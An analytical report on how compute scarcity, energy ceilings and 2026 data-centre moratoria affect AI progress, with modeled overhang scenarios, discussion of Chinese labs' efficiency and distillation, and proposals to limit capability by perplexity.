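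If scarcity were the main cause of efficiency, labs with fewer chips should get more out of each one. Epoch AI's estimates partly support this prediction. They cover the compute used in each model's final training run and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
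| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 138.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

GPT-5 used about 14 times as much compute as Alibaba's model and scored less than 5 points higher, though Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals about four months of progress at that rate. Alibaba's model also beat OpenAI's free model, gpt-oss-120b, which used almost the same amount of compute, but OpenAI had little reason to make a free model as strong as possible.

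Mertens and colleagues' study of MMLU-Pro scores is evidence against the idea that a shortage of compute makes labs more efficient. Microsoft, which was free to buy any chip, got far more out of its compute than DeepSeek did, probably because it had better data.

### Efficiency at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but not because its supply of compute was shrinking. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Labs had previously used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, new methods for teaching models to reason allow a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training to match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2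 million of older post-training.

Competition seems to have driven the change. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI needed a better product quickly, and a smaller model is faster to train and test.

Even so, Epoch AI argues that applying the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time or experiment compute than OpenAI had. A lab with more ideas than it can test is always somewhat short of compute, however much it owns. An energy ceiling would impose a harder limit, but OpenAI's case suggests that labs can find large savings without one. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to use post-training at that scale.

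Google has reported an even larger saving, though in running models rather than training them. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the energy used by the median text prompt in the Gemini app fell 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours. This figure includes electricity for AI chips, their host computers, idle machines and cooling. Carbon emissions per prompt fell 44-fold, more than energy use, because the electricity was also cleaner.

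Google measured its own product, and the median can fall for reasons other than better methods, such as people sending more short, simple questions. But even if the true saving were a third of Google's figure, it would be as large as the saving DeepSeek got over Llama from mixture-of-experts. A company that answers huge numbers of prompts has a strong reason to make each one cheaper to answer, whether or not it can buy more chips. Google is an imperfect comparison, though, because it may also have been waiting for electricity at some sites.

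### Borrowed models and hidden chips

Some of the apparent efficiency of Chinese models may come from distillation, because the compute estimate for a model that learns from a stronger one leaves out the compute used for the stronger model. DeepSeek openly used distillation from its own R1 reasoning model to improve V3.

*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3. He also claimed that Moonshot switched between ways of accessing the model to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Kratsios represents a government that wants to justify its controls, so the claim needs better evidence than a social media post.

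The delay to GLM-5.5 is more persuasive evidence. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November 2026, but better safeguards against distillation partly held it up, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times. Those safeguards did not reduce Z.ai's supply of chips. If losing access to American models' answers slows a Chinese lab down, some of the progress that outsiders credited to efficient methods came from those answers.

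Chinese labs have also had more chips than the rules suggest. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used others in Thailand. Ferreira (2026) adds in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that this would have broken Chinese import rules too, so Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that NVIDIA's chief executive disputed the White House account.

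*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. OpenAI's entire power supply at the end of 2025 was 1.9 GW, although the chips in China are presumably spread across many companies. The extra chips don't change the figures for individual training runs, which Epoch AI estimates separately, but they mean that some labs had much more compute for experiments than people assumed. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers have long relied on the tactics the United States is now blocking.

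The effect of the controls is harder to separate from ordinary thrift. DeepSeek's engineers present their work as a way for small teams to compete with companies that own tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and name Mistral, in France, as another start-up trying to do so. A small company would have looked for cheap methods even if it could have bought any chip. The slow links between H800s explain a few of DeepSeek's choices, but a tight budget could explain most of the others.

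### Has the gap with American labs closed?

Chinese models have not caught up with American ones, so efficiency has not fully replaced the missing compute. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that up to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap between the best Chinese and American models seems to have widened in the second half of 2025. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released four strong models between July and December, all scoring about 145 on the Epoch index. The best American score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. The scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so part of the widening could be noise.

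The gap did not keep growing at that pace. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which mostly come from China, had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points since January. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind on reasoning.

Converting points into months is imprecise. Epoch AI equates the 8 points with a lag of four months, but at 14 points a year the lag would be about seven months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that models come out at intervals, so a trailing model's score rarely has an exact match. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6. The nearest American frontier model above it came out eight months earlier and the nearest one below it almost a year earlier, so either figure could count as the lag.

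Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that on Stanford's measure, the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, and that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025. The amount of time this lead represents depends on the scale. On Epoch AI's scale, a 2.7% lead would be about four points, or three to four months of progress.

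On either measure, Chinese labs have stayed much closer to American labs than their compute alone would suggest. A lab that repeated American training runs seven months later would need about 2.3 times less compute than the leaders were using at that point, assuming the usual growth of 4.2 times a year. Alibaba's model used 14 times less compute than GPT-5 and was only about four months behind it. Better methods, copied methods and distillation must together have made up most of the difference, but no available evidence shows how much each contributed.

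### Shortages of power itself

No lab in these cases is known to have changed its research because it ran out of electricity. The nearest example is DeepSeek's request for chips with more power headroom, but that request concerned how much power a single chip can draw, and DeepSeek wanted to use more electricity. Google's paper measures energy as an environmental impact, not as a resource Google was unable to buy.

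If a lab moved researchers from larger models to efficiency because it learned that a data centre would open two years late, that would be a clear case of an energy ceiling changing its research. Some labs may already have done this without announcing it, since they rarely publish such decisions. Outsiders can see only that labs and their suppliers have ordered gas engines, fuel cells and turbines, which are attempts to get more power rather than to manage with less.

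## How large a jump could follow when the ceiling lifts

No AI lab has yet come out of a long power shortage, so nobody has measured how large a jump in capability would follow. Researchers have argued for years about a similar jump, but most of them consider one that follows a pause, when AI models stop improving while computing power keeps growing. An energy ceiling does nearly the reverse, holding back computing power while labs keep finding and using better methods, which would leave much less untapped improvement when the ceiling lifts.

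### From spare hardware to paused research

"Overhang" originally described the situation when someone builds the first very capable AI system. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the word for a situation in which enough computers to run many such systems already exist when the software is developed. One powerful system would then quickly become many. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a similar situation, in which a new algorithm uses existing computers far more efficiently than earlier algorithms did.

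The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the idea of a compute overhang in his book *Superintelligence* to discuss takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. *Taboo “compute overhang”* describes how the meaning then changed. The researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would begin before AI reached human level, so people started to use "overhang" for today's models too. The word could now mean that labs' training runs were still smaller than their chips and money allowed.

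In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued from this that developing advanced AI sooner would probably mean less of a compute overhang and therefore a slower takeoff, giving people more time to solve safety problems and adapt. The argument suited OpenAI, which was trying to develop AI soon. Critics of proposals to pause AI development use the same reasoning. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

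Tom Davidson made the newest version of the argument in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* in July 2026. Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause software progress from about 2030 while they keep building data centres. Davidson calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year before the buildup could take two weeks. Algorithms that the deal had banned would also be ready to use.

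A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objected that more compute can't shorten every step. If a trial takes a week to produce a result, running more trials at the same time won't produce that result sooner. Two weeks is therefore probably too short an estimate for the explosion, though it could still be much faster than it would have been.

Davidson leans toward starting with the opposite policy of adding no hardware and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Labs that wanted to speed up would then have to bring new compute online first, which takes time. An energy ceiling is closer to this policy than to Plan A.

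### Would progress resume or catch up?

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to a burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly and labs catch up with where they would have been without it.

If a lab trains no larger models for two years, it might then resume its old rate of progress and stay two years behind permanently, or it might return at once to the path it was on. Stein-Perlman expects something in between. To see why, consider a hypothetical training run in 2018 as large as GPT-4's. If the resulting model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute is what matters, and a lab can catch up by buying more of it. If the model would have been much worse, the lab also needs the years of learning in between.

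Stein-Perlman thinks a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the lab had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, because the lab would have learned from the smaller run. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, skilled staff and useful data, and a lab that stops improving its models loses some of each. Labs under an energy ceiling would lose less, because they could still release improved models and sell access to them.

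*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for what an in-between case could look like. It describes an 18-month takeoff in which compute doubles every six months. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. If a lab pauses for the first 12 months, it resumes with four times the compute and twice the research capacity. It then finishes in month 23 instead of month 18, making up about seven of the 12 months. If compute had not grown during the pause, the lab would have finished a full 12 months late.

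Whether a limit ends suddenly depends on what kind of limit it is. Stein-Perlman writes that a legal limit could expire on a fixed date or end when some condition is met. A court could also strike it down, or a government could repeal it out of fear that a rival country was pulling ahead. An expiry date gives labs time to prepare sites and chips, so it could produce a faster jump than a surprise court ruling. Stein-Perlman suggests raising a ceiling gradually instead of ending it all at once.

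### The search for overhang in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents and found no good ones. Heninger wanted cases in which an outside event stopped a technology from advancing while one of its main inputs kept improving, and the technology then rose quickly back toward its old trend. Heninger searched several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries on costs and production and from 21 case studies of technological progress.

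The land speed record came closest. Record speeds climbed until 1939, when industry turned to war work. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely quickly for two years, not quite reaching the old trend, before progress stopped again. Few people spent much money on the record, and Heninger suspects that someone would have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more.

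Prohibition is another possible example of an overhang, because the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. But Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make. Heninger could not find the cost data that would settle the question. Even optimists about nuclear power don't expect an overhang. They hope that lighter regulation would return construction costs to their 1960s level, not to the lower level they would have reached by now if the 1960s decline had continued.

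Heninger suggests some reasons overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists temporarily halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the guidelines that followed were stricter than the earlier rules. Investors and students also lose interest in a field that might stay closed, and its suppliers lose business and invest less.

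These reasons don't all apply equally to an energy ceiling. A turbine shortage isn't a government programme, and it ends when the turbines arrive. Investors would have less reason to leave, because AI companies would still be selling improved products. Chipmakers would lose some sales, but they would have customers who badly want more computing per watt.

Heninger's search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because very few technologies have gone through a long pause imposed from outside, which left only a handful of candidates. Warships may be an exception missing from the graphs. Treaties limited naval building between the world wars, and the US fleet then grew enormously in a few years. But World War II explains that growth better than a stock of unused technology does.

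Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the AI boom itself as an overhang being used up. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were available in digital form. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of that year, so unused inputs can make a field grow very quickly. But this growth, at about fivefold a year, was fast rather than sudden, and nothing had held AI back artificially beforehand. American car makers and British cotton mills likewise adopted new methods as they found them.

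### Does a pause leave less time in the end?

Many people who cite overhang say that it makes slowing down worse than carrying on. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, separates the claim that a pause helps less than it seems to, because some of the lost progress comes back quickly, from the claim that a pause does harm overall. The second claim is true only if the rebound is so fast that researchers end up with less time to study dangerous models than they would have had without a pause.

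The essay gives reasons to doubt that this would happen. If labs stop buying, chipmakers invest less in better designs and new factories, and fewer people enter the field. Many of the steps that labs skipped also have to happen in order, so working through them later could take nearly as long as it would have originally. People who fear an overhang mostly expect the dangerous final stretch of AI development to last only a couple of years, so a rebound would leave them worse off only if it took months rather than years.

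One reader replied that if three new generations of chips are each four times better, algorithms improve by the same amount, and labs double their spending every year, a training run after a three-year pause could be 64 × 64 × 8, or about 32,000, times larger. The number is alarming partly because it includes three years of growth, most of which would have happened without a pause. It also assumes that labs use none of that growth until the pause ends, which would not happen under an energy ceiling.

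Another reader argued that governments would probably limit only the largest training runs. The reader expected everything else to continue, since AI products already make money, and about 90% of the overhang to build up anyway. This is a good objection to the essay's claim that every input slows down, but it is weaker against a limit on all the power AI uses. Under that limit, a lab couldn't build up a large fleet of chips for customers and then switch it to training.

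### A three-year freeze, worked through

A simple model shows how much progress an energy ceiling could hold back and then release. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. Suppose that without a ceiling the power available for training doubles every year, which is slightly slower than the growth at the largest sites. Chips do 1.4 times more work per watt each year, and algorithms become three times more efficient:

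Normal growth in effective compute = 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4 times a year

Now suppose a ceiling freezes power for three years while chips and algorithms keep improving as before. Effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 each year and reaches 74 times its starting level. Without the ceiling it would have reached 593 times that level, 8 times as much, because power would have doubled three times.

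A factor of 8 is slightly less than one normal year of growth, so the lab has made about two years' progress in three. When the missing power arrives, effective compute rises eightfold and the lab returns to its earlier growth path. Each further year under the ceiling would add about four months of progress to the jump, bringing it to roughly 20 months after a five-year freeze.

Algorithmic efficiency would have to grow sixfold a year instead of threefold to make up for the missing annual factor of 2 on its own. The table shows the results at other rates.

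| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute after three years | Behind the no-ceiling path | Position once the missing power arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 13× | 44×, or 21 months | 10 months behind |
| 3× | 74× | 8×, or 12 months | Level |
| 4× | 176× | 3.4×, or 7 months | 5 months ahead |
| 6× | 593× | Level | 12 months ahead |

The jump is eightfold in every row because the lab has been using its better algorithms all along. Faster research under the ceiling raises the jump's starting point, and in this model only faster research can put AI ahead of where it would have been without the ceiling.

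The top row is more plausible than the bottom two. A gain of 1.7 times a year compounds to about fivefold over three years. That is between the earlier estimates of 4.3-fold if experiment compute doesn't grow at all and sixfold if it grows only as chips improve. Reaching 4 times a year would require algorithmic progress to speed up by about 26% on a logarithmic scale. If AI researchers respond to scarcity as the energy inventors Popp studied did, they would put only about 16% more effort into efficiency by the third year. They would also be short of compute for experiments.

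Stein-Perlman doubts that a limit on compute would speed up algorithmic research, partly because labs should already have found any savings they could. This argument is too strong, since labs may have left some good ideas unused. But those ideas would give a one-time gain, and the bottom row requires twice the normal yearly gain from algorithms for three years in a row.

The size of the jump also depends on the assumed starting rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, effective compute grows 28-fold a year. The missing factor of 8 is then worth only seven or eight months of progress, because most progress comes from better algorithms rather than more power.

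### Three ways the power could come back

So far the model has returned all the missing power at once, which would be very hard to do in practice.

Chips already waiting for power would have the quickest effect, but there are few of them now. Second Thoughts reports that rents for four-year-old H100 chips rose in 2026 because customers wanted every chip they could get. Suppose that three years into a ceiling, a lab had as many chips in storage as in use, and a new power plant let it switch them all on. Its compute would roughly double within weeks, equal to about four months of normal growth. For the full eightfold jump, the lab would need seven times as many chips in storage as in use, and finished buildings to put them in. Based on the cost of OpenAI's Abilene campus, that would mean more than $230 billion of idle equipment for every gigawatt in use. Investors would be unlikely to pay for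 that without a firm date for the power.

Building new power stations and lines would lift the ceiling more gradually. If power then grew fourfold a year instead of the usual twofold, the lab would halve the gap to its old path each year and catch up after three years. Until then, effective compute would grow about 17-fold a year, compared with 8.4-fold normally. On a logarithmic scale, progress would be only a third faster than usual, and many people outside the industry might not notice the difference.

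Even fourfold growth is optimistic, and at threefold growth catching up would take five years. Quartz gives four to seven years as the normal time for building out the grid. If the freeze had begun at the 30 GW that the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025, catching up after six years would take 1,920 GW, nearly four times what Horton's projection implies for American AI data centres in 2035. One lab might catch up by taking power from others, but the whole industry almost certainly could not.

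A government could remove a legal cap overnight, but the effect would depend on what the cap had covered. If it had limited all the power AI data centres use, repeal would let labs build, but they would still have to wait for equipment. They might already have sites, since projects blocked by a cap could be delayed rather than cancelled. Axios reports that early in 2026 Sightline Climate was tracking only nine cancelled data centre projects, and that most of the other troubled projects were delayed.

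If the cap applied only to training, training could expand much faster once it lifted. Labs could keep building data centres for customers under the cap, then switch them to training the day it ended. A lab could get its eightfold increase this way without connecting a new power plant, though customers would lose some service and the first model would still take perhaps 100 days to train.

| How the power returns | Growth in effective compute in the first year | Same growth at the normal pace | Time to catch up |
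|---|---|---|---|
| New power at 4× a year | 17× | 1.3 years | 3 years |
| Stored chips double the fleet, then new power at 4× a year | 34× | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| A cap on training ends and labs switch over existing machines | 67× | 2 years | At once |

All three rows assume that algorithms improved threefold a year throughout. The last row shows the jump that people fear, which comes from a law limiting how labs may use power, not from an electricity shortage.

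### Methods that nobody has tried on a large machine

The model also assumes that algorithms work equally well at every scale. If some work better on larger machines, the jump is bigger. Suppose a lab discovers something like the Transformer while the ceiling is in place. On the curves Gundlach and colleagues measured, an eightfold rise in compute makes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.2 times larger. Restoring the missing power would then raise effective compute about 18-fold, equal to about 16 months of normal growth instead of 12.

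A lab that found the same method with no ceiling would have benefited just as much as it grew. Scale-dependent methods therefore make the slowdown deeper and the rebound steeper, but they don't necessarily take AI beyond where it would have been without the ceiling. They would do so only if the shortage led labs to find them, for example by studying designs they would otherwise have been too busy to examine.

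Some methods would work less well than expected on the bigger machines, like the combination that saved only about half as much compute in the larger of Sanderson and colleagues' test models as in the smaller one. If everything labs learned under the ceiling lost half its value on those machines, the jump would shrink from eightfold to fourfold, which is about eight months of progress. Other methods would work better than expected, as sparse attention might have for a lab that had tested it only on the smaller model.

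A lab could not tell these cases apart until it had enough power to run the tests. Larger clusters also fail in new ways, and engineers need time to learn how to keep all the chips busy. A careful lab would therefore scale up in steps, perhaps doubling the size of its runs and checking the results before doubling it again. That would spread the jump over several months. A lab that feared a rival might skip these steps, and would then know less about what its new model could do.

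### Why a fast release could be dangerous

In the model, lifting the ceiling overnight raises effective compute from 74 to 593 times its starting level. Without a ceiling, labs would have taken a year to cover the same range and would probably have released several AI models along the way. Researchers could have tested each one, companies could have fixed the weaknesses it exposed, and governments could have anticipated what would come next. If the ceiling lifts suddenly, a single training run could cover the entire range.

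Suppose some dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, appears at 300 times the starting level. Labs reach that level in month 32 without a ceiling, and in month 36 with a three-year ceiling that lifts overnight. The world gets four more months to prepare, but loses the warning it would have had from slightly weaker models. If the ability appears at 50 times the starting level instead, the ceiling delays it from month 22 to month 33. The ceiling is still in place then, so how fast it later lifts does not matter for this ability.

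Much of the disagreement about overhang is about where in that range the danger lies. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable near the end, when models are more powerful and people better understand what they are dealing with. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) agrees, partly because stronger AI systems can help with safety research. On this view, an early ceiling that ends suddenly gives people extra time when it is least valuable, at the expense of time near the end. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors measure capabilities and that the government adjust its limits accordingly, which would avoid a sudden end.

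More power also lets a lab run more copies of the models it trains, which was the original worry about hardware. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run, so the machines that trained it could have run more than 1,000 copies. If AI systems were doing AI research by the time the ceiling lifted, the extra copies and experiments would speed up that research. The estimate Davidson uses implies that eight times the compute would make an intelligence explosion about four times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about three months.

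A ceiling could also bring competitors closer together. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) reports Ord's concern that a moratorium might leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when it ends. An energy ceiling that covered every lab would likewise slow the leader and give others time to copy its methods. When the ceiling lifted, labs that had been months apart could start the race almost level, with little time for tests.

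The potential for a jump can grow while a limit is still in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that secretly breaks an agreement to pause. If it breaks the agreement at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it does so two years later, it needs only 5.74 months because compute has kept growing, which leaves its rival less time to notice and respond. An energy ceiling that covered both countries would make this catch-up time shrink more slowly by slowing the growth of compute.

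### The time the ceiling bought

These dangers have to be weighed against three years of slower progress. In the model, labs under the ceiling reach each level of capability up to a year later than they otherwise would have. If the power returns through new construction, the delay fades over three more years without a jump. Safety researchers, companies and governments would have more time at every stage. Of the scenarios considered here, they lose time only if the power returns overnight, and then only at the levels of capability that the jump skips.

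In Gan's formal model, whether a delay followed by fast growth is safer depends on when the delay starts. In a scenario that uses the AI Futures Project's guesses, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that by 4.72 percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing about safety in the meantime. The lab waits while its models are still fairly harmless, then spends less time at each dangerous level because it has more compute. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab waits with a model that is already dangerous.

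Gan gets that result by assuming that moving through a given stretch of progress twice as fast is no more dangerous in total than moving at normal speed. People worried about overhang would reject that assumption. If haste makes mistakes more likely, the fast growth after the pause could cancel the benefit. Nobody has data on this, and the 4.72-point figure is far more precise than the guesses it is based on.

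Some supporters of Plan A accept the overhang problem and still favour slowing down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of the plan, puts the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh limits on compute, and 95% if the whole plan goes well. These are personal estimates, but the ranking is informative because the co-author also warns that a badly run slowdown could leave the world worse off. The co-author thinks that what people do with the extra time matters more than how many years they get.

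Labs don't have to use all the restored power to speed up research. Gan points out that if compute quadruples during a one-year delay, a lab can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use the rest to test its models or serve customers. A lab with close rivals would find that hard to do alone, since any rival could put the same power into a larger training run.

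## How limits on energy compare with limits on capability

The fastest jump in the previous section came when a legal limit ended, not when a physical shortage did. American politicians proposed many limits on data centres in 2026. Nearly all were moratoria, which pause new construction but leave existing machines running. The risk of a jump depends on which sites a moratorium covers, how long it lasts and what has to happen before it ends.

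### The moratoria of 2026

On 14 July, New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order covers discretionary state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 MW or more, according to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026) adds that the pause also applies to expansions, but not to projects whose applications were already complete. It lasts until the state finishes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year. The law firm Anderson Kill reads the order as requiring the study within 12 months, while Foley finds no fixed deadline.

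Ending the pause is unlikely to release much computing power at once. State officials will have a backlog of applications to review, and developers who win approval will still need grid connections and a year or more to build. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that requests for nearly 12 GW are waiting for a connection in the state. Even if developers meant to build all of that, it would equal only about seven months of the national growth that SemiAnalysis expects in 2026.

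New York's legislature had passed a broader bill in June, with a one-year pause for sites of 20 MW or more. Hochul had until December to sign or veto it, according to WinBuzzer's *New York Lawmakers Pass Roadblock For New Data Centers* (2026).

The strictest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its power, and any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met a long list of conditions, including requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers, and letting communities reject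 nearby data centres.

The bill would halt data centres already under construction until the moratorium ended. It would also halt the "upgrading" of existing ones, a term it does not define. If replacing old chips counts as upgrading, labs would lose the 1.4-fold yearly growth in compute that they can normally still achieve under an energy ceiling. New chips and unfinished sites could then accumulate at the same time. But the community approvals the bill requires would slow construction after the moratorium. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

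Towns and counties have done more than Congress. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings, 2026) reports that at least 100 localities had approved moratoria by July and at least 15 states had considered them. *Data Center Moratorium or Ban* (Bauschard, 2026) gives two examples from Michigan, a 180-day moratorium in Springfield Township and a 12-month one in Texas Township. Local governments have a legal reason to keep moratoria short and exempt projects with pending applications, because landowners might otherwise sue for compensation. Short moratoria and exemptions also limit the backlog that a moratorium can create.

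| Measure | Sites covered | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | 50 MW and above | About a year | The state finishes its study |
| New York legislature's bill | 20 MW and above | One year | The year runs out |
| Maine bill, which the governor vetoed | Above 20 MW | Until November 2027 | The date |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | AI "at scale", or above 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | No limit | Congress expressly ends it |
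| Local moratoria | Varies | Usually 6 months to 3 years | A date, a study or new rules |

### Do limits on construction reduce risk?

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented their bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The best argument for that claim is that a long moratorium would leave labs with less compute for experiments, which would slow both research and the growth of models.

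A short moratorium would have a much smaller effect. In the simple model from the previous section, freezing power for one year delays progress by about four months, plus the further delay from having fewer experiments. A state or local pause would cause a shorter delay, because developers can build elsewhere. Brookings does not expect moratoria to slow the national momentum behind projects already under way.

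Developers could also build in other countries. The federal bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The ban would keep American labs from moving their next cluster to the Gulf and would add to China's shortage of chips. It would be hard to enforce, since more than 1.5 GW of restricted NVIDIA chips may already have reached China under narrower rules.

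Opponents of a freeze worry most that China will catch up while American labs stand still. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow Chinese labs too, since they would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 supports this, because it was partly caused by better safeguards against copying American models. But Chinese labs also make independent progress, so a freeze on American labs alone would probably narrow the gap even as it slowed both sides. Chinese models trail by perhaps four to seven months, so a long freeze could erase the American lead.

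Overhang is another concern. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume "in a worse position". Leicht prefers pacing, which means choosing how fast AI develops and adjusting the speed as society becomes more or less able to cope. A moratorium is a crude tool for pacing because it controls only one input, and most of the 2026 versions end for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. For example, New York's order could end because the state had finished studying water use, even if AI systems were at their most dangerous that month.

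### Limiting what models can do

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough.

The suggested yardstick, perplexity, comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It measures how well a model predicts text and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is left with for each next token, so lower is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. In natural logarithms, the usual convention, that is a perplexity of about 2.

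For restricting capability, a limit on perplexity has an advantage over one on compute. A limit on operations or megawatts allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve, but a perplexity limit still applies when a lab needs only a tenth of the compute to reach it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a comment making this point from a METR employee speaking personally. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater efficiency, which a limit on compute alone would miss.

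Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss is measured after pretraining and does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would push labs to do more reinforcement learning.

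OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, on the company's graph, GPT-5.2 predicts text hardly better than GPT-4 did almost three years earlier. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in between, including its reasoning models. The flat stretch could partly be a measurement error, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and tested on only a small amount of text.

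Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress such a limit would leave. Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models from their perplexity and release date. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026, and anyone can download their weights. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

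If the same were true of the leading labs, a perplexity limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is. Labs under a limit would put far more effort into reinforcement learning, and might either speed it up or run out of easy gains.

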